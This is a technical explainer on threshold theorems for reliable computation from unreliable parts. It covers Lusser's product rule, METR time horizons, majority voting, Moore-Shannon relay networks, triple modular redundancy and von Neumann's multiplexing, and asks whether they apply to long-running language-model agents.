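# Threshold theorems for reliable computation from unreliable components, and whether they apply to AI agents

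## What a threshold theorem says and why long agent runs raise the question

A threshold theorem states that a machine built from unreliable parts can be made as reliable as its designer likes, provided each part errs less often than some fixed rate. This requires extra parts in the right arrangement, but their number stays modest even when the computation is very long. John von Neumann gave the first such result, for noisy logic gates, in the 1950s, and physicists and computer scientists proved counterparts for quantum computers in the 1990s. People who build AI systems have become interested only recently. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model make more than a million puzzle moves in a row without a mistake, using error correction they liken to that in digital and quantum computers.

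### Agents, calls and samples

A large language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A call is one request that sends the model a prompt and returns a finished response. Each response is called a sample, and two calls with the same prompt can produce different samples. Samples vary more when the temperature setting is higher, because less probable tokens are picked more often. When the temperature is near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token, so repeated samples are nearly identical.

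An agent puts such calls in a loop. Each response names an action, such as editing a file or running a command. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the prompt of the next call. Meyerson and Qiu (2025), in *Position*, use the wider term "language-based algorithm" for any algorithm in which a language model performs at least one step. They treat an agent as a component with a limited scope that a designer can fit into a larger system. They measure computation in units of the work needed to generate one token. The call is a more useful unit for reliability, because someone can check the answer it returns or compare it with another.

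### The product rule

Suppose a task has *n* steps and the agent makes one call for each. A step here is the smallest unit of the task that gets its own call and its own check. Let *e* be the component error rate, the probability that a call gives a wrong output when its input is right, and suppose that nothing corrects a mistake once it has happened. The first step goes right with probability 1 − *e*. Given that it did, the second has a right input and also succeeds with probability 1 − *e*, and so on down the chain. The chance of a clean run is the product of these factors:

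P(clean run) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

The rule holds even if the steps depend on one another, because each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that every earlier step did. But it assumes that *e* is the same at every step. Meyerson and colleagues give the general version, in which each step has its own probability of success and the run's probability of success is their product.

| Component error rate | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
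|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 5 in 100 million | 99.9995% | 99.995% | 95% |

The 37% figure recurs because (1 − *e*)ⁿ is close to exp(−*en*) when *e* is small, and exp(−1) is about 0.37. A model with a 1% error rate makes its first mistake, on average, at the hundredth step. The same model would score 99% on an ordinary benchmark of separate questions, which most people would consider solved. For a model to have a 95% chance of finishing a million steps without a mistake, *en* has to be about 0.051, so *e* has to be about 5 in 100 million.

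Better models are one way to get there, but halving the error rate only doubles the number of steps an agent can complete at a given chance of success. Moving from 1% to 5 in 100 million means cutting the error rate by a factor of almost 200,000. Handing the whole task to the model in a single call doesn't help either. Meyerson and colleagues point out that the chance of a long response being right also decays exponentially with its length, and that the growing context makes the later parts less reliable. Splitting the task into separate calls leaves just as many places for a mistake, but a check between calls can catch a mistake before it spreads.

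### The general form of the theorem

Threshold theorems concern the other route, which leaves the components as they are and adds redundancy. The machine does or stores the same thing several times so that it can outvote or detect errors. Different theorems cover different machines and kinds of noise, but most have the following form. There is a constant threshold *e*\* greater than zero. If the component error rate *e* is below *e*\*, then for any tolerated failure probability δ, any ideal computation of *n* steps has a redundant version, made entirely of components with error rate *e*, that gives the right result with probability at least 1 − δ. The redundant version needs roughly *n* × (log(*n*/δ))ᶜ components, where the exponent *c* depends on the construction. The guarantee holds only if something reliable reads the final answer off the copies, since a faulty last component could otherwise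 spoil a perfect computation.

The statement is strong because *e*\* depends on neither *n* nor δ. Components reliable enough for a thousand protected steps are also reliable enough for a billion if somewhat more redundancy is added.

The logarithm comes from how quickly redundancy reduces errors. A run of *n* steps fails with probability at most δ if each protected step fails with probability at most δ/*n*. For a million steps and a tolerated failure probability of 5%, that is again 5 in 100 million per step. Suppose each extra unit of redundancy halves the chance that a step fails. Starting from 1%, eighteen units bring it below the target, and ten more are enough for a computation a thousand times as long. The overhead, meaning the number of unreliable components that replace one ideal component, therefore grows much more slowly than the length of the computation. Above the threshold,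 the added components introduce more errors than they remove.

The theorems depend on five premises that circuit designers can often satisfy through engineering but that agent designers cannot take for granted.

1. Errors are independent, or depend on each other only weakly. If one copy's mistake makes the same mistake likelier in the next copy, a majority can be wrong together. Copies of a logic gate mostly fail for unrelated physical reasons, whereas repeated calls to one model share everything the model learned in training.
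2. Every component is below the threshold. A good average does not suffice. If a single step out of a million draws more wrong answers than right ones, more votes make the wrong answer surer, and that step alone can lose the run. Meyerson and colleagues state the condition informally for their own method: the model must be likely to produce a correct answer at each step, and no incorrect answer may be more likely.
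3. There is a known way to compare copies and tell a deviant one apart. With bits this is trivial, as two bits either agree or differ. Two paragraphs of text can differ in every word and mean the same, or differ in one digit that matters. The million-move experiment avoided the difficulty by counting two answers as equal only if the moves matched exactly.
4. The computation already exists as a list of small steps. A circuit diagram is such a list. For a task like "find out why this program crashes", somebody has to write the list first, and an error in it is beyond the reach of voting on the individual steps. Meyerson and colleagues assume that the steps are given. Meyerson and Qiu make the same assumption openly in their analysis under the name "oracle decomposition", a division of the problem that arrives from outside, however one might obtain it.
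5. Correction outpaces the arrival of errors. Restoration, the work of bringing a partly corrupted set of copies back towards agreement, has to come round before too many copies have gone bad, and the components that do the restoring make errors of their own.

### Clean runs and successful runs

The product rule gives the probability of an error-free run, but most users of an agent want a correct final result, which doesn't require every step to be right. A programmer who introduces a bug, sees a test fail and fixes the bug has still succeeded. Suppose, as a simple model, that an agent notices and repairs a fraction *r* of its mistakes before they do lasting harm. The rate of unrepaired mistakes per step is then *e*(1 − *r*). If *e* is 1% and *r* is 99%, a run of 1,000 steps succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with 0.004% without repairs.

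A threshold theorem shows that a fault-tolerant machine can produce the right result even though its components keep failing. Similarly, "zero errors" in the million-move run means that the answer accepted at each step was correct, although individual samples could be wrong.

Meyerson and colleagues anticipate the objection that requiring perfection is the wrong test because large real tasks may tolerate a few errors. They reply that requiring perfection exposes every kind of error likely to occur over a long run, and that some safety-critical systems can tolerate no errors. The strength of the objection depends on the task. The uncorrected product rule is too pessimistic for work in which mistakes are easy to detect and can be undone, such as code with good tests. It is about right where a mistake would go unnoticed or be irreversible, as when an agent sends money to the wrong account.

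### How long a task agents can finish

The best-known measurements of agents on long tasks come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR times skilled professionals on each task, runs the agent on it six times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). It publishes the human times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. These horizons measure the difficulty of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and do not directly indicate how long an agent can run unattended.

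In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon estimates. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* gives the model's 50% horizon as about sixteen hours, and METR warns that measurements above sixteen hours are unreliable with the tasks it had. The 80% horizon is much shorter, about four hours according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

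Such estimates have wide margins of error. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that plausible errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would barely change how fast they double.

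In November 2026, METR published a new round of harder evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the round adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those that call for judgment than on coding. Models also designed new evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful.

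Success rates in daily work are lower than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its coding agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March (iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). Success varied greatly with the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring model training and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve the models. Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, where the figure allows for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

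Converting a horizon into an error rate per step requires assumptions. If a sixteen-hour task took an agent 1,000 calls and half the runs succeeded, the product rule would put the rate of fatal, unrepaired errors at about 0.07% per call, more than 10,000 times the rate required for a million clean steps. If failures also occurred at a constant rate over time, a 50% horizon of sixteen hours would imply an 80% horizon of about five hours, close to the reported four, and a 99% horizon of about fourteen minutes.

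METR's own data are evidence against that constant rate. METR reports that on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Failures are thus concentrated in particular tasks. This limits the value of redundancy, because rerunning the agent and taking a vote can rescue a task on which it sometimes fails, but hardly one on which it fails every time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and those that take 30, though it rises steadily outside that range. If length alone drove failure, the longer tasks in that range should have been much harder. However, these are different tasks rather than longer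 versions of the same task, so the finding limits what we can infer about steps from human time but does not refute the product rule.

The horizons also leave out the levels of reliability at which threshold theorems become interesting. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because an accurate one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort it. METR expects the trend there to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%. Marcus objects that nobody knows whether the curves continue without data at 95% or 99%, and that a 50% standard does not address reliability at all. He is right about the present state of reliability, and METR's expectation remains an extrapolation. Runs are also scored on their end result, so a run in which the agent made and corrected many mistakes counts the same as one without mistakes. Very few of the tasks are "punishing", a term from METR's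 own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. Witkin reproduces the list in *Against the METR graph*.

METR's long tasks also differ from the computations that threshold theorems cover, which are already divided into parts. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task in its sense is hard to divide, like debugging a complex system in which each repair brings up new problems. The question is whether, and on which tasks, the five premises hold well enough for language-model agents that redundancy can make long runs reliable when single calls are not.

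## Series, parallel and majority-voted systems

The product rule for an agent's run comes from reliability engineering, which calculates how often machines fail from how often their parts fail. Engineers usually work with a component's reliability *r*, the probability that it works when needed, which equals 1 − *e*. A system's reliability depends on *r* and on how many of its components have to work. The formulas below assume that components fail independently, so they overestimate reliability when failures have a common cause, such as a shared power supply.

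### How many components have to work

A series system works only if all of its *n* components work. Its reliability is the product of theirs, which for equal components is

R(series) = *r*ⁿ

A chain of model calls without any correction is a series system, and it is usually less reliable than its weakest link. If the calls fail independently, the chain's reliability is the product of their individual reliabilities. TU Berlin's *System Reliability* notes that this product can never exceed its smallest factor, and that adding a component can only lower it.

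Engineers call the formula Lusser's law, after the German aircraft engineer Robert Lusser, though Rausand and Haugen's *History of Risk Assessment* credits it to both Lusser and the mathematician Eric Pieruschka. According to GlobalSpec's *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1*, Lusser worked on the wartime test programme of the V-1 flying bomb and later joined the US Army's Redstone Arsenal. MacTutor's *A brief history of reliability* repeats a post-war report that the first ten V-1s all failed, although their builders had tried to use high-quality parts. The product law explains how this can happen in a machine that has very many parts and needs all of them to work.

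A parallel system works if at least one component works. It fails only if all of them fail, so

R(parallel) = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

Three components in parallel, each with a reliability of 0.9, have a combined reliability of 0.999. The formula suits lamps in a room, where any one of them gives light. For three answers to a calculation, it holds only if a reliable check picks out the right one, because a right answer is useless until it can be identified.

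A *k*-out-of-*n* system works if at least *k* of its *n* components work. Its reliability is the sum of the probabilities that exactly *k*, exactly *k* + 1, and so on up to *n* components work:

R(*k* of *n*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *r*ⁱ (1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* components out of *n*. Setting *k* to *n* gives the series formula, and setting *k* to 1 gives the parallel one. For a majority vote, *k* is just over half of *n*.

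| Component reliability | Series, 3 of 3 | Parallel, 1 of 3 | Majority, 2 of 3 | Majority, 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.970 | 0.999999 | 0.9997 | 0.99999 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.991 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.784 | 0.352 | 0.317 |

Parallel redundancy helps at any reliability above zero, but a majority vote helps only when each component is right more than half the time. At a reliability of 0.5, voting changes nothing, and at 0.4 a vote among five components is less reliable than a vote among three.

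### Moore and Shannon's relay networks

A relay is a switch operated by an electric current. When current flows through its coil, a contact should close and complete another circuit, and when the current stops, the contact should open. The relay can fail in two ways. Let *a* be the probability that the contact closes when it should, and *c* the probability that it closes when it should not. A perfect relay has *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.

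Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, showed how to replace one unreliable relay with a network of equally unreliable ones. All the relays receive the same signal at the same time, and *Brick-wall lattice paths and applications* (2018) describes their states as independent random variables with the same probability of being closed. The network counts as closed if current can flow from one end to the other.

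Connecting two relays in series or in parallel makes one kind of failure less likely and the other more likely. Two relays in series conduct only if both are closed. If each has *a* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1, this cuts the probability of false closing from 0.1 to 0.01 but also lowers the probability of correct closing from 0.9 to 0.81. Two of the same relays in parallel conduct if either is closed, which raises the probability of correct closing to 0.99 and of false closing to 0.19.

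Four relays can reduce both. Put two in series, do the same with another two, and connect the pairs in parallel. If a single relay is closed with probability *p*, a pair conducts with probability *p*² and fails to conduct with probability 1 − *p*². Both pairs fail to conduct with probability (1 − *p*²)². The network is therefore closed with probability

1 − (1 − *p*²)² = 2*p*² − *p*⁴

If each relay closes with probability 0.9, the four-relay network closes with probability 0.964, and if each closes with probability 0.1, the network closes with probability 0.020. The designer can then treat this network as a single better relay, build a larger network from four of them, and repeat the process.

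| Relays | Closes when it should | Closes when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 0.020 |
| 16 | 0.995 | 0.0008 |
| 64 | 0.9999 | 0.0000013 |

The errors shrink faster at each level because each new error rate is roughly proportional to the square of the old one. A small probability *c* of false closing becomes about 2*c*², and a small probability *e* of failing to close becomes about 4*e*².

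Four is also the smallest number of relays that can survive any single failure of either kind. To withstand one contact stuck closed, every path through the network must contain at least two relays. To withstand one stuck open, the network must be impossible to cut by removing fewer than two relays. Drăgoi, Cowell and colleagues restate a theorem of Moore and Shannon's in *How Reliable are Compositions of Series and Parallel Networks Compared with Hammocks?* that the number of relays must be at least the product of these two minimums, here two times two.

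The graph of 2*p*² − *p*⁴ against *p* is S-shaped, flat near 0 and 1 and steep in between. The network is closed exactly as often as a single relay when 2*p*² − *p*⁴ = *p*. Apart from 0 and 1 themselves, the only solution between 0 and 1 is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Above this value the network is closed more often than a single relay, and below it less often. Repeated substitution therefore drives every starting value above 0.618 towards 1 and every value below it towards 0. John von Neumann obtained the same curve and the same 0.618 threshold for a circuit of logic gates in *Probabilistic Logics*, a set of lectures he gave in 1952 and published in 1956.

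So the four-relay network works if *a* is above 0.618 and *c* is below it. If a relay has *a* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.1, both are below 0.618, and repeated substitution would produce a network that almost never closes. Wiring the four relays as two parallel pairs in series solves this, because that network has the mirror-image curve, which crosses the diagonal at 0.382. It raises *a* from 0.6 to 0.71 and lowers *c* from 0.1 to 0.036.

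Such adjustments work for any relay whose *a* and *c* differ. Suppose that *a* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.7, both above the two crossing points. A path of 20 such relays in series closes with probability 0.12 when it should and 0.0008 when it should not. Both probabilities are small, but their ratio is about 150, compared with 1.3 for a single relay. Forty of these paths in parallel close with probability 0.994 when they should and 0.031 when they should not.

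The general argument has the same two stages. A series path of *n* relays raises the ratio between the two probabilities to (*a*/*c*)ⁿ, which grows without limit as *n* increases if *a* is larger than *c*. The designer then chooses a number of parallel paths that is large compared with 1/*a*ⁿ and small compared with 1/*c*ⁿ. With long enough paths, the network almost always closes when it should and almost never when it should not. If *a* is smaller than *c*, the relay responds backwards, and the designer can correct this by inverting the signal. The method fails only if *a* equals *c*, because the contact's position then gives no information about the signal. This layout uses relays inefficiently (800 in the example), but it shows why relays don't have to meet a fixed standard of reliability.

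Such poor components suffice because the model assumes perfect wiring. The relays make errors but the connections between them do not, so adding relays never adds a new kind of error. In circuits built from logic gates, the parts that correct errors are themselves noisy gates, so each gate has to meet a minimum standard of reliability. Drăgoi and colleagues estimate that relay networks need a hundredth to a thousandth of the redundancy that gate-level schemes need.

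Systems of language-model calls can resemble either case. If ordinary software counts identical answers, the counting is practically error-free, like the wiring between relays. If another model reads the answers and chooses among them, the correction step is also prone to error.

The best network also depends on which kind of failure is more common. Stephenson, in a US Air Force thesis from the early 1960s, gave an example in which each part conducts when it should not 10% of the time and fails to conduct when it should 0.04% of the time. Putting four parts in series cuts the total failure rate from about 10% to 0.17%, and putting two such paths in parallel cuts it to 0.02%. A designer who knew only the parts' total failure rate could not have chosen that layout.

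### Triple modular redundancy

A computer module such as an adder does more than open and close like a switch, so connecting the outputs of three adders does not make the sum more reliable. Designers instead triple the module and add a voter, a small circuit that passes on the output that at least two of the three share. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) analysed this design in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* for space and military computers that nobody can repair during operation. Designers use three copies because two that disagree reveal an error but not which copy made it, whereas with three the odd one out is probably wrong (Florida State University lecture notes, 2006).

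The tripled module works if all three copies work, which has probability *r*³, or if exactly one fails, which has probability 3*r*²(1 − *r*). With a perfect voter the sum is

R = 3*r*² − 2*r*³

If each module fails with probability *e*, the voted system fails with probability 3*e*² − 2*e*³. Modules that each fail once in a hundred uses therefore give a system that fails about three times in ten thousand. Setting R equal to *r* gives (2*r* − 1)(*r* − 1) = 0, so the break-even point is *r* = 0.5. Lyons and Vanderkulk conclude that redundancy greatly improves a system that is already reliable, but is of little use in an unreliable one and may do harm.

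Three single-bit outputs always produce a majority, but three written answers can all differ, so the designer needs a rule for that case.

The voter is also a single point of failure. If it works with probability *v*, the reliability of the whole system is *v* × (3*r*² − 2*r*³), which cannot exceed *v*, however reliable the modules are. Voting on the outputs of several voters requires a further voter, which can also fail. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compared this problem to the old question of who will watch the watchman.

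Lyons and Vanderkulk triple the voters as well. Each of the three copies in the next stage gets its own voter, which reads all three outputs of the stage before. A faulty voter feeds a wrong input to only one copy, and the voters of the following stage outvote that copy. A voter's failure has the same effect as a failure of the copy it feeds, so the two count as one unit with reliability *rv*, and the stage has reliability 3(*rv*)² − 2(*rv*)³. The machine still needs a component after the last stage to turn the three outputs into one.

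### Where to put the redundancy

A chain of 1,000 modules, each with a reliability of 0.999, succeeds 36.8% of the time without redundancy if every module has to work. The same is true of an agent's run of 1,000 calls with a component error rate of 0.1%, if every call has to be correct. Tripling the equipment can make the success rate either worse or much better, depending on where the votes take place.

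| Arrangement | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One chain, no redundancy | 36.8% |
| Whole chain tripled, one perfect vote at the end | 30.6% |
| Every module tripled, perfect vote after each | 99.7% |
| Every module tripled, one voter of reliability 0.999 after each | 36.7% |
| Every module and every voter tripled, voters of reliability 0.999 | 98.8% |

Tripling the whole chain lowers reliability, because a complete chain has a reliability of only 0.368, which is below the break-even point. The formula 3*r*² − 2*r*³ gives 0.306 for the tripled chain. Running an agent three times in full and voting on the final results is the same arrangement. If errors are independent and nothing is repaired along the way, the vote would be less reliable than a single run of this length.

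Voting after each module succeeds with the same modules. Three copies of the chain contain 3,000 modules, and on average three of them fail. With a single vote at the end, the result is lost if two of the copies each have a failure anywhere in the chain. With a vote after every module, the machine fails only if two copies of the same module fail. The chance of that is about 3 in a million for each module and 0.3% for the whole chain.

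The rule extends beyond majority voting. Udwadia's *A Note on the Reliability of Redundant Systems* finds that redundancy for single components is generally better than redundancy for whole subsystems. With a perfect check that recognises a working copy, two copies of the whole chain above would succeed 60% of the time. Two copies of each module, with such a check after each pair, would succeed 99.9% of the time.

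Imperfect voters limit how finely a designer should divide the machine. If each stage has a single voter as unreliable as a module, the machine is slightly less reliable than the plain chain, because the 1,000 voters are themselves in series and the tripled modules still fail occasionally. Tripling the voters keeps most of the gain from tripling the modules, but voter failures alone then make each stage fail at least about 3 times in a million, however small its module. These failures add up as the designer divides the same machine into more modules, and Lyons and Vanderkulk show that the machine's reliability eventually falls to zero.

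They find that the best division makes each module about as likely to fail as the voter in front of it. Failure rates grow roughly with the amount of circuitry, so the voters then need about as much circuitry as the modules, and the machine is six times its original size. A much smaller machine can get most of the benefit. In their example, a computer must run for as long as its mean time to failure without redundancy, which it would survive 36.8% of the time. Dividing it into 1,000 modules raises this to the maximum of 98.8%. With 67 modules it reaches 95% at only 3.2 times its original size. Reaching 95% without redundancy would require components that last about twenty times as long.

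The calculation assumes that all modules are equally reliable. Unequal reliabilities lower the result. In the extreme case, 999 modules are perfect and one has a reliability of 0.368. Without redundancy, the chain still succeeds 36.8% of the time, but tripling every module reduces this to 30.6%.

Real computers also have parts that feed many others. Lyons and Vanderkulk consider a timing generator that sends pulses to many modules. They compare a single generator with three generators that each drive one copy of the modules, with no voter in between. If one of the three fails, so does every module in its copy, and any further failure in the other two copies is then fatal. If the generators are equally reliable, a single one is better when the modules it drives have less than about an 82% chance of all surviving without redundancy. Their simulations on an IBM 704 computer confirmed that replacing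 some tripled parts that lack voters with single parts improves a design.

The launch vehicle digital computer, which IBM built to guide the Saturn V rocket, used triple modular redundancy. Its designers divided the logic into seven modules, far fewer than the theoretical optimum, then tripled each one and placed voters between them. A NASA guide to spaceborne computers describes triple modular redundancy as popular for computer logic, and also describes methods that rely on detecting faults. In one, the computer keeps two copies of a memory and reads from the first until it detects an error, then switches to the second. It loses data only if both copies fail at the same location at once. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's experimental STAR computer kept unpowered spares and replaced a unit when it found a permanent fault. These methods need fewer working copies than voting does, but they can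 correct only the errors that the machine detects.

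## Von Neumann's construction of reliable automata from noisy gates

A machine with tripled modules and voters still becomes less reliable with every further stage. Ten years before Lyons and Vanderkulk analysed such machines, John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) gave two constructions that use redundancy to limit errors however long the computation runs, even if the gates that do the correcting are as unreliable as the rest. The first keeps the error at a constant level but needs an astronomical number of gates. The second makes the error as small as the designer likes but replaces each wire with a bundle of thousands.

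### The noisy-gate model

A logic gate takes one or more bits and produces one bit. In von Neumann's model, every gate, including those that vote, gives the wrong bit with probability *e* each time it operates, independently of the other gates and of the state of the network. He takes *e* to be below ½, because a gate that is usually wrong can be treated as a fairly good gate for the opposite function. This works only with bits, since knowing that a written answer is probably wrong does not reveal the right one.

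A gate that feeds its own output back into its input shows what errors do over time. It should repeat a stored 1 for ever. After *s* cycles its output is still 1 with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2*e*)ˢ

If *e* is 1%, the probability that the output still matches the stored value is 57% after 100 cycles. This is higher than the 37% chance of no errors because a second error undoes the first. As *s* grows, the probability tends to ½, where the output is unrelated to the value the gate originally stored. Von Neumann considered this loss of relevance the real difficulty, more than the occasional wrong bit.

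### Triplication and the limit of 1/6

The first construction uses majority gates, which do the same job as the voters in triple modular redundancy. The designer builds three separate copies of a circuit and connects their outputs to a majority gate. Let *h* be the probability that one copy's output is wrong. If the copies err independently, the majority is wrong with probability *t* = 3*h*² − 2*h*³, as for tripled modules. The majority gate then gives a wrong output in two cases: the majority is wrong and the gate works, or the majority is right and the gate fails. The new error is therefore

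*h*′ = (1 − *e*)*t* + *e*(1 − *t*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*h*² − 2*h*³)

Three copies of this enlarged circuit can feed another majority gate, and so on. The table starts with lines that are wrong 5% of the time.

| Rounds of voting | Error on the line, *e* = 1% | Error on the line, *e* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 1.71% | 20.4% |
| 2 | 1.09% | 26.5% |
| 3 | 1.03% | 30.4% |
| 10 | 1.03% | 42.2% |

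The error rate settles near 1.03% with the better gates. With the worse ones, each vote adds more errors than it corrects, so the error rate climbs towards 50%.

The error stops changing when *h*′ = *h*. One solution is always *h* = ½, since a line that carries no information still carries none after a vote. Dividing that solution out of the equation leaves a quadratic:

(1 − 2*e*)*h*² − (1 − 2*e*)*h* + *e* = 0

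Its solutions are

*h* = ½ (1 ± √((1 − 6*e*)/(1 − 2*e*)))

The roots of the quadratic are real and different from ½ only if *e* is below 1/6, or about 16.7%. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) notes that the discriminant gives this limit without solving the quadratic. The discriminant is (1 − 2*e*)(1 − 6*e*), which turns negative when *e* rises above 1/6.

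When *e* is below 1/6, repeated voting drives any starting error under ½ to the lower solution, roughly *e* + 3*e*² for small *e*, and any starting error above ½ to the upper solution, where the line is almost always wrong. A line needs these two stable levels to hold a bit. Once *e* reaches 1/6, ½ is the only solution left, and the error on every line tends to ½ regardless of its starting value.

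The number 1/6 comes from two effects on *h* when it is close to ½. Taking the majority multiplies the distance between *h* and ½ by 1.5, and the gate's errors multiply it by 1 − 2*e*. The distance grows only if 1.5 × (1 − 2*e*) is more than 1, which requires *e* below 1/6. Later proofs showed that 1/6 is the exact limit for a wider class of circuits.

Gates just under the limit are of little practical use. At *e* = 16%, the error settles at 38%, and even at 8% it settles at about 11%.

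### Why the first construction grows too large

The recursion assumes that the three inputs of a majority gate would be equal if there were no errors. This holds when the gate is used for voting, but not generally when it is used for computation. For example, a majority gate with one input fixed at 0 acts as an AND gate, because it outputs 1 only if both other inputs are 1. If the correct values of those two inputs are 0 and 1, an error in the input that should be 0 is enough to make the output wrong. In general, the error probabilities of the inputs add up, and the output is wrong with a probability of up to *e* + 3*h*.

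Von Neumann therefore alternates the two uses. Majority gates first vote on three copies of each signal, which lowers the error, and a computing gate then raises it again. The error level holds from one computing gate to the next if

*e* + 3[*e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*h*² − 2*h*³)] ≤ *h*

This has a solution below ½ only if *e* is less than about 0.73%. At that limit, the lines are wrong 6% of the time. To keep them at 2%, the gates may err at most 0.41% of the time. Von Neumann didn't consider 0.73% an absolute limit, because more rounds of voting between computing gates would raise it. More voting can't raise the limit of 1/6, because above it even a gate whose inputs should all agree can't produce an output more reliable than those inputs.

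The error level no longer depends on how many gates a signal passes through, but the size of the circuit grows exponentially with that number. The copies must not share any gates, or their errors would not be independent. Protecting the last gate therefore takes three complete copies of the protected circuit that leads up to it. Each of these contains three copies of the circuit that leads up to its own last gate, and so on back to the inputs. If the longest chain from input to output has *m* gates, the protected circuit has about 3ᵐ gates. Von Neumann did not consider a chain of 160 gates excessive for an ordinary calculation, but protecting it would take about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates, by his reckoning more than the number of electrons in the universe.

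Lyons and Vanderkulk's machines avoid this growth because the three voters in each stage all read the same three modules. But as a result, two simultaneous faults corrupt all three lines, and no later stage can repair them. Shannon judged that the first construction had only logical importance.

### The last gate

A second shortcoming is that triplication cannot make an answer carried on a single wire more reliable than the last gate that produces it. Suppose that earlier errors would cause a perfect last gate to give the wrong answer with probability *q*. A real gate that errs with probability *e* gives the wrong answer with probability *e* + *q*(1 − 2*e*), which is at least *e*. The 1.03% error rate that repeated voting reaches with 1% gates is therefore nearly the best that any circuit of such gates can achieve on one wire.

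An agent faces the same limit if a final model call reads the earlier answers and writes the result, and nobody checks that call.

Von Neumann avoided relying on a single output wire by sending the result out on a bundle of wires, a method he called multiplexing. Most of the wires carry the correct value, and whoever uses the result has to read the bundle as a whole.

### How multiplexing works

The designer draws the circuit as if its gates were perfect, then replaces every wire with a bundle of *N* wires that should all carry the same bit. For a chosen threshold Δ smaller than ½, a bundle stands for 1 if at least a fraction 1 − Δ of its wires carry 1, and for 0 if at most a fraction Δ do. Any fraction in between counts as a malfunction.

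Each gate of the original circuit becomes an *executive organ*, which is *N* parallel copies of the gate. Each copy takes one wire from every input bundle and supplies one wire of the output bundle. A few bad input wires spoil only a few output wires, but the errors accumulate. Von Neumann gives an example with majority gates, bundles of five wires and a Δ of 1/5. If two input bundles each have four wires at 1 and the third has none, the output should be 1. But if the bad wires in the first two bundles go to different gates, only three of the five output wires carry 1. The share of wrong wires rises from 20% in each of those two bundles to 40% in the output, which puts the output in the undecided zone.

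A *restoring organ* after each executive organ therefore pushes the bundle back towards agreement. When built from majority gates, it groups the bundle's wires in threes, takes the majority value of each group and copies it onto three wires. If a fraction *a* of the wires carry 1, about 3*a*² − 2*a*³ of them carry 1 afterwards. The organ reduces the share of wrong wires most when that share is about 21%, bringing it down to about 12%.

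Splitting creates a new problem because the three wires that come out of one gate always carry the same value. If they all went into the same gate at the next restoring organ, that gate would take the majority of three identical values and could not correct an error in them. Cruikshank and Jacobs (2016) point out in *High-Threshold Low-Overhead Fault-Tolerant Classical Computation and the Replacement of Measurements* that repeatedly running majority gates on the same three bits can only reduce reliability. Von Neumann therefore scrambles the wires with a *random permutation* before they reach the gates, so that in a large bundle, two wires from the same gate rarely meet at the next one.

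Von Neumann did the calculations for a different gate, the NAND gate, whose output is 0 only if both inputs are 1. It has only two inputs, which simplifies the statistics, and NAND gates alone can perform any logical function. A restoring organ made of NAND gates splits the bundle in two, scrambles it and pairs the wires up at *N* gates. Because a NAND gate with two equal inputs inverts them, the organ needs two layers to return the original value. Without gate errors, the two layers turn a fraction *a* into 2*a*² − *a*⁴, as in the four-relay network.

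In this example of one complete operation, the gates err 0.5% of the time. Both input bundles stand for 1, so the output should be 0, but 5% of the wires in each input bundle are wrong.

1. The executive organ produces a bundle in which 10.2% of the wires carry 1. The errors of the inputs have added up, and the gates have contributed a few of their own.
2. The first restoring layer inverts the bundle, and 98.5% of the wires now carry 1.
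3. The second layer inverts it back, and 3.5% of the wires carry 1.

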